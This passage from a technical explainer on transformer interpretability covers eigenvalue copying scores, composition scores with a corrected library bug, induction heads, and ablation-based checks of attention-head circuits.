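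Shlegeris concluded more broadly that one can't understand such weights without knowing what text the model will see. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends to programming keywords and writes nothing. Someone who read only the head's entries for nouns would miss its behavior in code, which depends on the entries for keywords in the same table. The weights don't show how often keywords and nouns occur together, and a researcher needs that information to choose which of the 2.5 billion entries to compare. For trained language models, Shlegeris reported only informal tests, in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model "somewhat but not excellently".

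## Eigenvalues as a test for copying: measurements on small models

The QK and OV circuits of a head are too large to read in full, and their largest entries don't show what the head does overall. Elhage and colleagues therefore tried to summarize each matrix in one number. They began with copying, in which a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, because most heads in their one-layer models seemed to devote much of their capacity to it. A copying matrix returns something like its input, and so does any matrix acting on its own eigenvectors, so eigenvalues were a natural candidate.

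### What a positive eigenvalue means

Let $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ be a head's OV circuit, with a column for each source token and a row for each output token. An eigenvector $v$ of $M$ assigns a weight to each token in the vocabulary. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, then attending to tokens in the proportions given by $v$ changes the logits in those same proportions, so the tokens in $v$ raise their own logits as a group.

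Take a vocabulary of four tokens, "he", "him", "she" and "her", and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Mv = 4v .$$

Attending to "he" raises "he" and "him" by 1 and lowers "she" and "her" by 1. Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs, as this one does, so they usually describe two groups of tokens, where attending to a token in one group raises that group's tokens and lowers the other's. A group can be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different spellings of one word. In models slightly larger than those in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. A positive eigenvalue can reflect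 this copying of a property that many words share.

If $\lambda$ is negative, the group lowers its own scores. Some heads had large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$ and attended mostly to the present token, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that these heads might erase information from the residual stream. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs $a \pm bi$, and each pair describes a rotation that turns one mixture of tokens into another.

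### The score and how to compute it

The eigenvalue score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} ,$$

where $|a + bi| = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. It is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. In a complex pair, the imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still count in the denominator, so rotation pulls the score toward zero.

Some papers describe this score inaccurately. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the number of positive real eigenvalues, which can lead to a different conclusion. With eigenvalues of 9, −1, −1 and −1, only one in four is positive, but the score is 6/12 = 0.5 because large eigenvalues count for more. Adhikari uses the formula above but calls the result the fraction of positive eigenvalues, although it can be negative.

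Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. Fortunately, $M$ is a product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ has 64 columns and $B = W_V W_E$ has 64 rows. Suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ for some nonzero $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = B\,(ABv) = \lambda\, (Bv) .$$

$Bv$ can't be zero, because $A(Bv) = \lambda v$ is not. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, and the same argument with $A$ and $B$ swapped shows that the two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. But $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$ is only 64 × 64, so at least 49,936 of the eigenvalues of $M$ are zero and don't affect the score.

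The head of size one that we worked out by hand earlier shows the shortcut at its simplest. It had $W_V = (1 \;\; 2)$ and $W_O = (3, 1)^\top$. Multiplied in the other order, they give a single number, $W_V W_O = 3 + 2 = 5$, and the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are indeed 5 and 0. Its largest singular value is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, however, so the shortcut does not work for singular values. (Elhage and colleagues later found that their own software had used a similar shortcut for a quantity that depends on singular values.)

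To interpret a score, we also need to know what a head would get by chance. Elhage and colleagues compared their heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. The eigenvalues of these matrices are as likely to be positive as negative, and many are complex. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, so the theory of Ginibre matrices doesn't strictly apply to it, but with random initial weights its eigenvalues followed a similar distribution.

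We can use this to estimate how much the score differs from zero by chance. In a 64 × 64 Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/64, the eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the 64 diagonal entries, which has a standard deviation of 1. The eigenvalues are spread almost evenly over a disc of radius 1, at an average distance of 2/3 from the center, so their absolute values add up to about 43. The score of an untrained head should therefore usually be within about 0.05 of zero.

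### What the score showed in 2021

In a trained one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads as significantly copying, which agreed with what they had already seen when they inspected the expanded weights. The comparison with random weights shows that training produced the positive eigenvalues, but not that these heads only copy, because a head that copies some of the time could easily score higher than random weights.

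The two-layer model gave the score a harder test, because the proposed mechanism for induction heads requires them both to copy tokens and to match identical ones. Carried through to the vocabulary, the matrix for the matching is

$$W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

A positive eigenvalue of this matrix means that a group of tokens attends to positions preceded by the same group. Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads by their scores on the two matrices, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores were high.

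"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises the concern that this test might be circular. The heads were first noticed because they read an unusually large amount from the previous-token head, and the test was then applied to the matrix that describes that connection. The paper answers that a large connection need not be positive. This is right, because replacing a matrix with its negative leaves its size unchanged but reverses its score. The selection also did not favor heads whose OV circuits copy. What these heads did was already known from their attention patterns, so the eigenvalues did not discover induction heads, but the mechanism passed a test it could have failed.

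### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues also warned that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a matrix copies. Its eigenvectors need not be at right angles, so a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own logits. Two tokens are enough to show this:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2.

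The eigenvectors explain how this can happen. They are $(3, -2)$ for the eigenvalue 1 and $(1, -1)$ for the eigenvalue 2, and they point in almost the same direction, about 11 degrees apart. To build the first token from them, we have to subtract one from the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} - 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} - 4\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

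The matrix doubles the part we subtract and leaves the other part unchanged, so the first entry becomes negative. This head promotes the second token whichever token it attends to.

A positive score does guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, which Elhage and colleagues call "copying on average". This is because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace, which here is $1 + 2 = -1 + 4$. The converse also holds, so we can get the sign of the score from the average diagonal entry alone. We need the eigenvalues themselves only for the denominator, which sets the size of the score.

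Elhage and colleagues considered two alternative tests. One looks at the diagonal of the OV circuit to see whether each token raises its own logit. The other counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. (A looser version accepts a token that is among the few it raises most, to allow for variants with a capital letter or a leading space.) In their models these tests also pointed to copying. In general the tests can disagree, as two more matrices show:

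$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| OV circuit | Eigenvalue score | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| $M_2$ | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| $M_3$ | 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

$M_2$ mainly raises the first token by 10 when the head attends to the second. Changing that 10 to zero or a million would not change the eigenvalues. With $M_3$, each token raises the other more than itself, which is closer to the opposite of copying.

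$M_3$ also shows that the score depends on something the model's predictions do not. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so we can subtract the mean from each column without changing the head's effect on the probabilities. $M_3$ then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and −1, and the score drops from 0.5 to −1. It makes sense to subtract these means before computing a score. This doesn't help with $M_1$, whose score stays at 1.

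Counting the tokens that raise their own logit more than any other token's avoids all these problems, but it misses heads that copy a property shared by many words. For example, a head that copies grammatical gender may raise the logits of hundreds of other words more than the logit of the word it attended to.

A head with a score near zero can still have structure. Ferrando and colleagues describe successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as the days of the week. For an ideal successor head on the seven days, the matrix maps each day to the next, and its eigenvalues are seven equally spaced points on a circle. These add up to zero, so the head gets the same score we would expect from random weights.

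Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue score as a working measure, though they said it was probably not the best one. It takes little compute and is usually a good guide to which heads might copy. Showing that a particular head copies particular tokens requires examining the columns for those tokens.

### Eigenvalues and the choice of axes

As noted earlier, any invertible change of coordinates in the residual stream preserves the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$, but not always those of $W_{QK}$. To see why, let an invertible matrix $S$ turn $x$ into $Sx$. Adjusting the weights to match gives

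$$W_{OV} \to S\, W_{OV}\, S^{-1}, \qquad W_{QK} \to S^{-\top}\, W_{QK}\, S^{-1}.$$

If $W_{OV} v = \lambda v$, then $(S W_{OV} S^{-1})(Sv) = \lambda\, (Sv)$. The eigenvector moves to the new coordinates and the eigenvalue stays the same. For $W_{QK}$ the same argument works only if $S^{-\top} = S$, which is true of rotations and reflections but not of stretches.

To see how much this matters, let both matrices be

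$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a score of 0. Now store the first coordinate of the stream at a third of its size, and triple the weights that read it. $W_{OV}$ does not change. In $W_{QK}$ the 1 becomes a 9, and the score rises to 0.8. If we shrink the second coordinate instead, the score falls to −0.8. The head gives every pair of tokens the same attention score in all three cases. (RMSNorm, as we saw, rules out such stretches.)

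Expanding the QK matrix to the vocabulary removes this problem. In $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, the factors of $S$ cancel because the embedding matrix changes too. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of expanded matrix in their test of induction heads.

But another ambiguity remains, because the softmax only compares the attention scores that one query gives to different keys. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the attention. With two tokens, a QK circuit whose entries are all 5 attends evenly to both, just like one whose entries are all 0. The circuit of fives has eigenvalues 10 and 0, so its eigenvalue score is 1, even though it does no matching. Elhage and colleagues noted that QK weights are not comparable between different queries, and that there is no clearly correct way to normalize them. QK eigenvalue scores therefore call for more cautious interpretation than OV ones.

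### From eigenvalues to behavior

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked induction heads through the training of 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters to find out whether these heads account for in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. They no longer used eigenvalues to define an induction head, because the analysis becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs. In these models, a head in a later layer reads a residual stream that includes MLP output, so the embedding matrix alone doesn't describe its input.

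Instead, they defined induction heads by what the heads do with random tokens, which a model can't predict from ordinary knowledge of language:

1. For copying, they gave the model 25 random tokens and calculated the head's direct effect on the logits. They subtracted the mean, kept only the increases, and measured what share of them went to the token that the head attended to.
2. For prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that induction would pick.

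They then checked both tests against the weights of their small attention-only models. The copying test correlated well with the eigenvalue score of the OV matrix. The prefix-matching test correlated well with a measure they called the trace of QK eigenvalues. To compute it, they took the matching matrix between a head and each earlier head, weighted each matrix by how consistently the earlier head attended to the previous token, summed the matrices and took the trace. The agreement supports both the eigenvalue measures and the tests that replaced them in models where both apply, but it doesn't show whether they would agree in a model with MLPs.

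Despite its name, the QK measure can be computed without finding eigenvalues. It is a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so it measures how strongly tokens match themselves. Unlike the eigenvalue score, it also depends on the overall size of the weights. Olsson and colleagues saw the curves bend when they reduced weight decay (a pull on the weights toward zero) at about 5 billion training tokens, after the induction heads had already formed.

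The QK measure is built on previous-token heads, so it would also miss induction heads that work without them. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of such a mechanism in GPT-2, which stores position information in the residual stream. An earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and copies that earlier copy's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there.

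In larger models, a copying score can leave out much of what a head does. In a 40-layer model, one head that copied text literally had a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helped translate between English, French and German, scored 0.20 for copying but 0.85 for prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers need to process this head's output further. The copying test and the eigenvalue score both follow only the direct route from the head to the logits, so both would tend to underrate such a head. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. Ferrando and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to.

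Neither eigenvalues nor behavioral scores measure how much a head matters to the model. Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that measures this more directly. In two-layer attention-only models, Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and also allowing matches on the two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple rule thus left about a third of the induction head's effect unexplained, which an eigenvalue score near 1 would not have shown.

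*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also shows why removal matters. In eight small open models, the best induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the best head hurt copying significantly more than removing random heads in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head.

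### Models trained on a single task

Other researchers have applied the eigenvalue score to models small enough to study almost completely. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a model with three layers of eight heads to continue sequences of 40-dimensional vectors. Each vector is the previous one multiplied by a number $c$, plus a fixed vector $d$, and the model must infer $c$ and $d$ from the sequence. The model reached a mean squared error of 0.0001.

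When they plotted the matrices of the third-layer heads, the QK matrices looked like the identity and the OV matrices like the negative of the identity. They concluded that these heads find vectors similar to the current one and subtract them, which corrects an overestimate from the first layer. The eigenvalue scores confirmed the negative copying already visible in the plots.

They also replaced the QK matrix in five of the third-layer heads with an approximation to the identity, and the error stayed at 0.0001. They couldn't use the identity itself because the head size was 64 and the stream had 128 dimensions. Instead, they used a random query matrix and its pseudoinverse, whose product leaves 64 dimensions unchanged and erases the rest.

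This suggests that the heads don't need any finer detail in their QK matrices. However, Bhargav and Gu don't report a comparison with a replacement matrix unlike the identity. If the error hardly depends on where these heads attend, such a matrix might have worked just as well. Rounding the error to four decimal places could also hide a large change, since both 0.00006 and 0.00014 round to 0.0001.

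The first layer's OV matrices didn't look like copying matrices. But when Bhargav and Gu applied them to vectors from the residual stream, the output was close to a multiple of the input, with an $R^2$ of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for random vectors. They propose that the heads copy within the space that the embeddings occupy and write other information outside it. Their evidence is that the part of the output outside this space had 84% of the length of the whole. But 88 of the 128 dimensions lie outside the space, so a vector in a random direction would have about $\sqrt{88/128} = 83\%$ of its length there. The difference in $R^2$ is better evidence. Whether or not they are right, the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ reflect every direction in the stream, including those that real inputs rarely use. The expanded OV circuit avoids this by starting from the embeddings.

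Adhikari used expanded circuits to study the two-head model that picks the correct name from two. The model has eight tokens, an eight-dimensional stream and heads of size four, and it was trained on all 60 possible sequences. Adhikari first compared each head's output with the directions of the two names. One head's output was closest to the sum of the two directions, and the other's was closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, so adding the outputs favors the correct name.

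The OV eigenvalues fit this account. The head that writes the sum amplifies what it reads without rotating or reversing it. The head that writes the difference has half its eigenvalues positive and half complex with negative real parts. Adhikari presents this as support for the roles already inferred from the outputs.

The QK eigenvalues are harder to interpret. The head that writes the sum has a real eigenvalue of about −5.2 and a pair at about $2.3 \pm 1.6i$, which give

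$$\frac{-5.2 + 2.3 + 2.3}{5.2 + 2.8 + 2.8} \approx -0.06 .$$

The other head has an eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a score of −0.65, which Adhikari reads as strong suppression. But the model gives its answer at the last position, which always holds the same marker token. In a one-layer model, only the attention from that position can affect the answer, and it depends on the position terms and just one of the QK circuit's eight rows. The eigenvalues depend on all eight rows, so the suppression may have no effect on the task. The head with the near-zero score attended mostly by position, a pattern that an eigenvalue score computed from token embeddings can't describe. Its attention pattern looked the same when Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding.

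In these studies, researchers knew or suspected what a head did before they looked at its eigenvalues. An informal replication in 2026 started with the eigenvalues instead. A newcomer to interpretability trained a six-layer model to predict Nietzsche's writings one character at a time, then scored each of its 24 heads. One head in the last layer scored 0.615, and the next highest score was 0.35.

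The score led the researcher to this head, but it was the attention pattern that showed it to be an induction head. The eigenvectors mixed all the characters together and were hard to read, so the researcher examined individual entries of the OV circuit. Quotation marks had the strongest effect on their own logit, and an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing one. Both findings suggested that the head might keep track of punctuation that needs closing. On a handful of test sentences, however, it did not attend specifically to unclosed quotation marks, and it attended to the latest bracket whether or not that bracket still needed closing.

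## Measuring how heads combine, and the error in the first measurement

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, too many to study one at a time. To find the pairs worth studying, Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score, which uses only the weights to estimate how much a later head reads of what an earlier head writes. Their first set of scores contained an error, which they later corrected publicly.

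### The composition score

An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or its values (V-composition, which creates virtual heads). Each route has its own score.

Suppose the earlier head (1) has added $W_{OV}^{(1)} y$ to the stream at the position that the later head (2) might attend to. The later head's attention score then contains the term $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, y$, so the product of the two matrices determines the effect. The K-composition score is the size of this product divided by the sizes of its factors:

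$$C_K = \frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\; \|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F} .$$

For Q-composition, we replace $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ with its transpose, because the earlier head's output enters on the other side of the bilinear form. For V-composition, we replace $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ with $W_{OV}^{(2)}$.

The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$, or equivalently of its squared singular values. It measures how large a matrix's outputs typically are when its inputs have no preferred direction. The division makes the score independent of the overall size of either head's weights and keeps it between 0 and 1. When the earlier head writes only to the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, a later head scores 1 if it reads only that coordinate, 0 if it reads only the second, and $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ if it reads both equally.

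Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rewrites the score in terms of singular vectors:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl} .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the later head's total squared strength that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the corresponding share for the earlier head's $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions. If we rotate either head at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d_{\text{model}}$, so two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Elhage and colleagues estimated a baseline of this kind from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it.

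The formula also shows that most heads can't score near 1. If two heads use the same 64 dimensions and spread their strength evenly over them, $C^2$ is 1/64 and the score is 0.125. A higher score requires both heads to concentrate their strength in a few directions.

### The swapped product

Elhage and colleagues wrote a library that handled these large, low-rank matrices through their smaller factors. It used the shortcut described earlier, which swaps $AB$ for the smaller $BA$. The swap is valid for traces and nonzero eigenvalues, but the library also applied it to the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't work. Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, suggested that the programmer may have carried the rule for eigenvalues over to singular values. A small example shows the problem:

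$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = 1 .$$

Both products have trace 1, but $AB$ has norm $\sqrt5$ and $BA$ has norm 1. A valid shortcut is to compute $\|AB\|_F^2$ as the trace of $(A^\top A)(BB^\top)$, which here is $1 \cdot 5$. Wang uses shortcuts of this kind to score all the connections in GPT-2 small, including those of its MLP neurons, in 15 seconds.

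For K-composition, the library should have computed the first of these norms, but it computed the second or a similar one:

$$\|W_Q^{(2)\top}\, W_K^{(2)}\, W_O^{(1)}\, W_V^{(1)}\|_F , \qquad \|W_K^{(2)}\, W_O^{(1)}\, W_V^{(1)}\, W_Q^{(2)\top}\|_F .$$

In the second norm, $W_V^{(1)}$ is next to $W_Q^{(2)\top}$, and their product is large when the later head's queries read the same directions that the earlier head copies from. So the faulty score was high only if the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote and its queries also read the directions the earlier head copied from. Induction heads do both, since they compare the current token with a token that the previous-token head has copied.

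We can see the effect by reducing the composed matrix to $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. The later head then attends from tokens with a component along $u$ to positions where the earlier head has copied something with a component along $v$. The correct norm is 1 whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$. The swapped norm is $|v^\top u|$, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A head that attended from verbs to any word preceded by "the" would also depend on K-composition, but its faulty score could be close to 0.

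With the faulty scores, the two-layer model seemed very simple, and the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads. The corrected figure still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the longer matches discussed earlier. Olah wrote that the model contained more composition than it had seemed to, and that the bug affected only this diagram.

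The bug is relevant to the worry that the eigenvalue test of induction heads was circular. The swapped product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the correct one, and a matrix with large eigenvalues can't have a small Frobenius norm. The faulty score therefore favored pairs with large eigenvalues, which made the selection less independent of the test than it had seemed. But the score did not favor eigenvalues of either sign, so the test is still evidence for the mechanism.

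### A check by ablation

Composition scores rate one pair of heads at a time, so they could miss many weak virtual heads that matter together. Elhage and colleagues' reruns with saved attention patterns, described earlier, showed that such heads did not matter much together in the two-layer model. The reruns don't use composition scores, so the bug does not affect their result. The procedure works at any depth. In each new run, every head writes its saved output from the previous run, so the new run includes paths through one more head. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of paths of that length. A model with 12 attention layers and no MLPs would need 13 runs, although it has trillions of paths.

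In the two-layer model, virtual heads had little effect on the loss, even together. This result doesn't depend on composition scores, so the bug doesn't affect it. But it covers only V-composition, because the saved attention patterns already include all the effects of Q- and K-composition. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the procedure could isolate those two. They also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, and Adhikari found a very small model that depends on one.

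### "Talking Heads": scoring one component at a time

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tried the composition score on heads in GPT-2 small whose roles other researchers had established. The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first. Inhibition heads read that head's output through their values (V-composition) and write a signal that a mover head reads through its queries (Q-composition). The mover head copies whichever name it attends to, and the signal turns the mover head's attention away from "John", so it copies "Mary".

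The ordinary score did not reveal this chain, because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the SVD to split each head's matrix into its 64 components and scored the components separately.

For an OV component $\sigma u v^\top$ and a later matrix $R$, the strength $\sigma$ cancels:

$$\frac{\|R\,\sigma u v^\top\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\sigma} = \frac{|Ru|}{\|R\|_F} .$$

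The score therefore depends only on how strongly the later head responds to the direction $u$. The square of the whole head's score is an average of the squared component scores, weighted by $\sigma^2$, so it can hide a single strong connection. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components, of which 63 score 0.036, the chance level, and one scores 0.3. The whole head then scores only 0.052.

After the split, the connections between heads stood out. Among the components of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), one had a score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads each had a dominant component too, and the duplicate-token head had two.

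K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head showed no such outlier. One possible reason is that an induction head must distinguish thousands of tokens, which takes many directions, whereas the inhibition signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second. K-composition can still use few directions when the signal is simple. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that changed a correct multiple-choice answer after reading a persuasive text. A few heads copied the chosen option, and a single direction at the option tokens largely controlled where those heads attended. Sun and colleagues traced this signal to heads in earlier layers that read keywords in the persuasive text.

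Merullo and colleagues tested their components in several ways:

- They removed one component at a time and measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%. The exception was head 7.3, where removal had little effect.
- They kept only one component in each inhibition head. With the components picked out by the composition score, the difference in attention fell from 0.7 to 0.3. With the components that had the largest singular values, it fell to 0.04, so the strongest components were not the ones that carried the signal.
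- They replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its component's output direction. Scaling it one way turned the mover head away from the first name, and scaling it the other way turned it away from the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

They also swapped the signal between pairs of sentences that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. The two numbers are compatible, because removing the whole preference would leave the model favoring neither name on average. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this task did only somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the preference and switching the name in 45.1% of cases.

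The same components affected a different task. The model read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied three inhibition components together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the mover head to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions shrank and began to break up. Setting the components to values in a suitable region raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%, and accuracy on eight objects to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the result shows that these directions control which object the model retrieves, but it doesn't give the model a way to find the right one by itself.

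The method has limits as a way to discover new circuits. The component that scored highest with the mover head came from head 8.3, which had no known role. Head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited a later verb, such as "book" before "reading", and about 5% to nouns that did not, so it might help determine which token the mover head copies. But adding a multiple of head 8.3's output direction raised the mover head's attention to the relevant token only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently, which is only weak support for that hypothesis.

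Another difficulty is that singular directions are not always unique. If two singular values are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular directions is equally valid. The post *formalizing composition* argues that a measure of composition should not depend on which pair is chosen. The score for whole heads does not, but scores for single components may.

Merullo and colleagues also found an inhibition head with one dominant component in Pythia-160m. They note that RoPE prevents a clean calculation of Q- and K-composition scores because it gives each distance between tokens a separate QK matrix.

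### Do the scores predict causal effects?

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that the composition score gives too much weight to directions with large singular values. Their alternative measures only how much two heads' 64-dimensional subspaces overlap, on a scale from 0 to 64, regardless of singular values. In a two-layer model with two previous-token heads, this measure clearly linked both to the main induction head, while the composition score linked only one.

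In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agreed, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, since a pair can qualify by scoring high on only one measure. The choice of measure still affects which pairs a researcher would examine first. Pairs with the highest subspace overlap more often contained heads with known roles than the top pairs on the other measure did. This favors the new measure, though most of those roles come from studies of a single task, and nobody may have studied the heads without known roles.

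Wang computed composition scores for all pairs of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that 70–89% of the pairs differed clearly from chance. Some scored well below chance, which means that the later head reads little from the directions the earlier one writes to. Because most pairs differ from chance, that difference is a poor reason to single out a pair. The scores were more useful for grouping heads. One group contained all five of a model's known induction heads, and removing the group eliminated 94.7% of that model's in-context copying. This result supports the grouping but doesn't show that each connection within the group matters, because removing every induction head should damage copying however the heads are found.

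Wang also pooled the scores of all heads to find two directions in the residual stream. Deleting these directions removed 82–96% of induction in six models. This is stronger evidence that the scores can identify directions that induction depends on, since two directions are a tiny part of the stream.

Researchers have also tested the best-known connection directly, by removing the previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports how often three models then predicted the correct token on synthetic induction tests:

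| Model | Intact | Without 8–9 previous-token heads | Without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The results for Pythia and OLMo fit the idea that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, although the intact models were rarely right. In OLMoE, removing random heads did most of the same damage, so that result is much weaker evidence about this connection.

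Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested a related score across whole Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences. For each component, such as a head or an MLP, they measured how much its output made later heads' attention scores vary from one position to another. They then subtracted that output from what later attention layers read and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and this decline was between 0.72 and 0.86. For the corresponding score on MLPs, it was between 0.86 and 0.96. These results do not validate weight-only scores for individual pairs, because the scores also use the model's activity on real text and the test covers each component's total influence on later layers.

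Chen and colleagues also traced contributions backward through GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The inhibition heads typically ranked first among the heads feeding the mover heads' queries, but only tenth among those feeding the keys. This matches the circuit other researchers had found by intervention. However, components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the sentence contained a repeated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like a constant bias, so a large contribution does not by itself show that a component matters for the task.

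## Reading singular vectors from the weights alone

Composition scores can identify a direction that one head writes and another reads, but not what the direction means. For the inhibition heads, researchers already knew the meaning from earlier experiments. Some researchers interpret directions in unstudied heads by translating them into words using only the weights. This needs no input text and little computation, but it is hard to know when a readable list of words is evidence about the model.

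### From a direction to a list of words

Each term $\sigma u v^\top$ in the SVD of a head's OV matrix has an input direction $v$, which the head reads, and an output direction $u$, which it writes. To interpret $u$, we multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and look at the tokens with the highest numbers. Apart from the final normalisation, these numbers are how much $u$ would change each logit if no later layer responded to it. To interpret $v$, we take its dot product with each token's embedding, which measures how strongly that token activates the direction.

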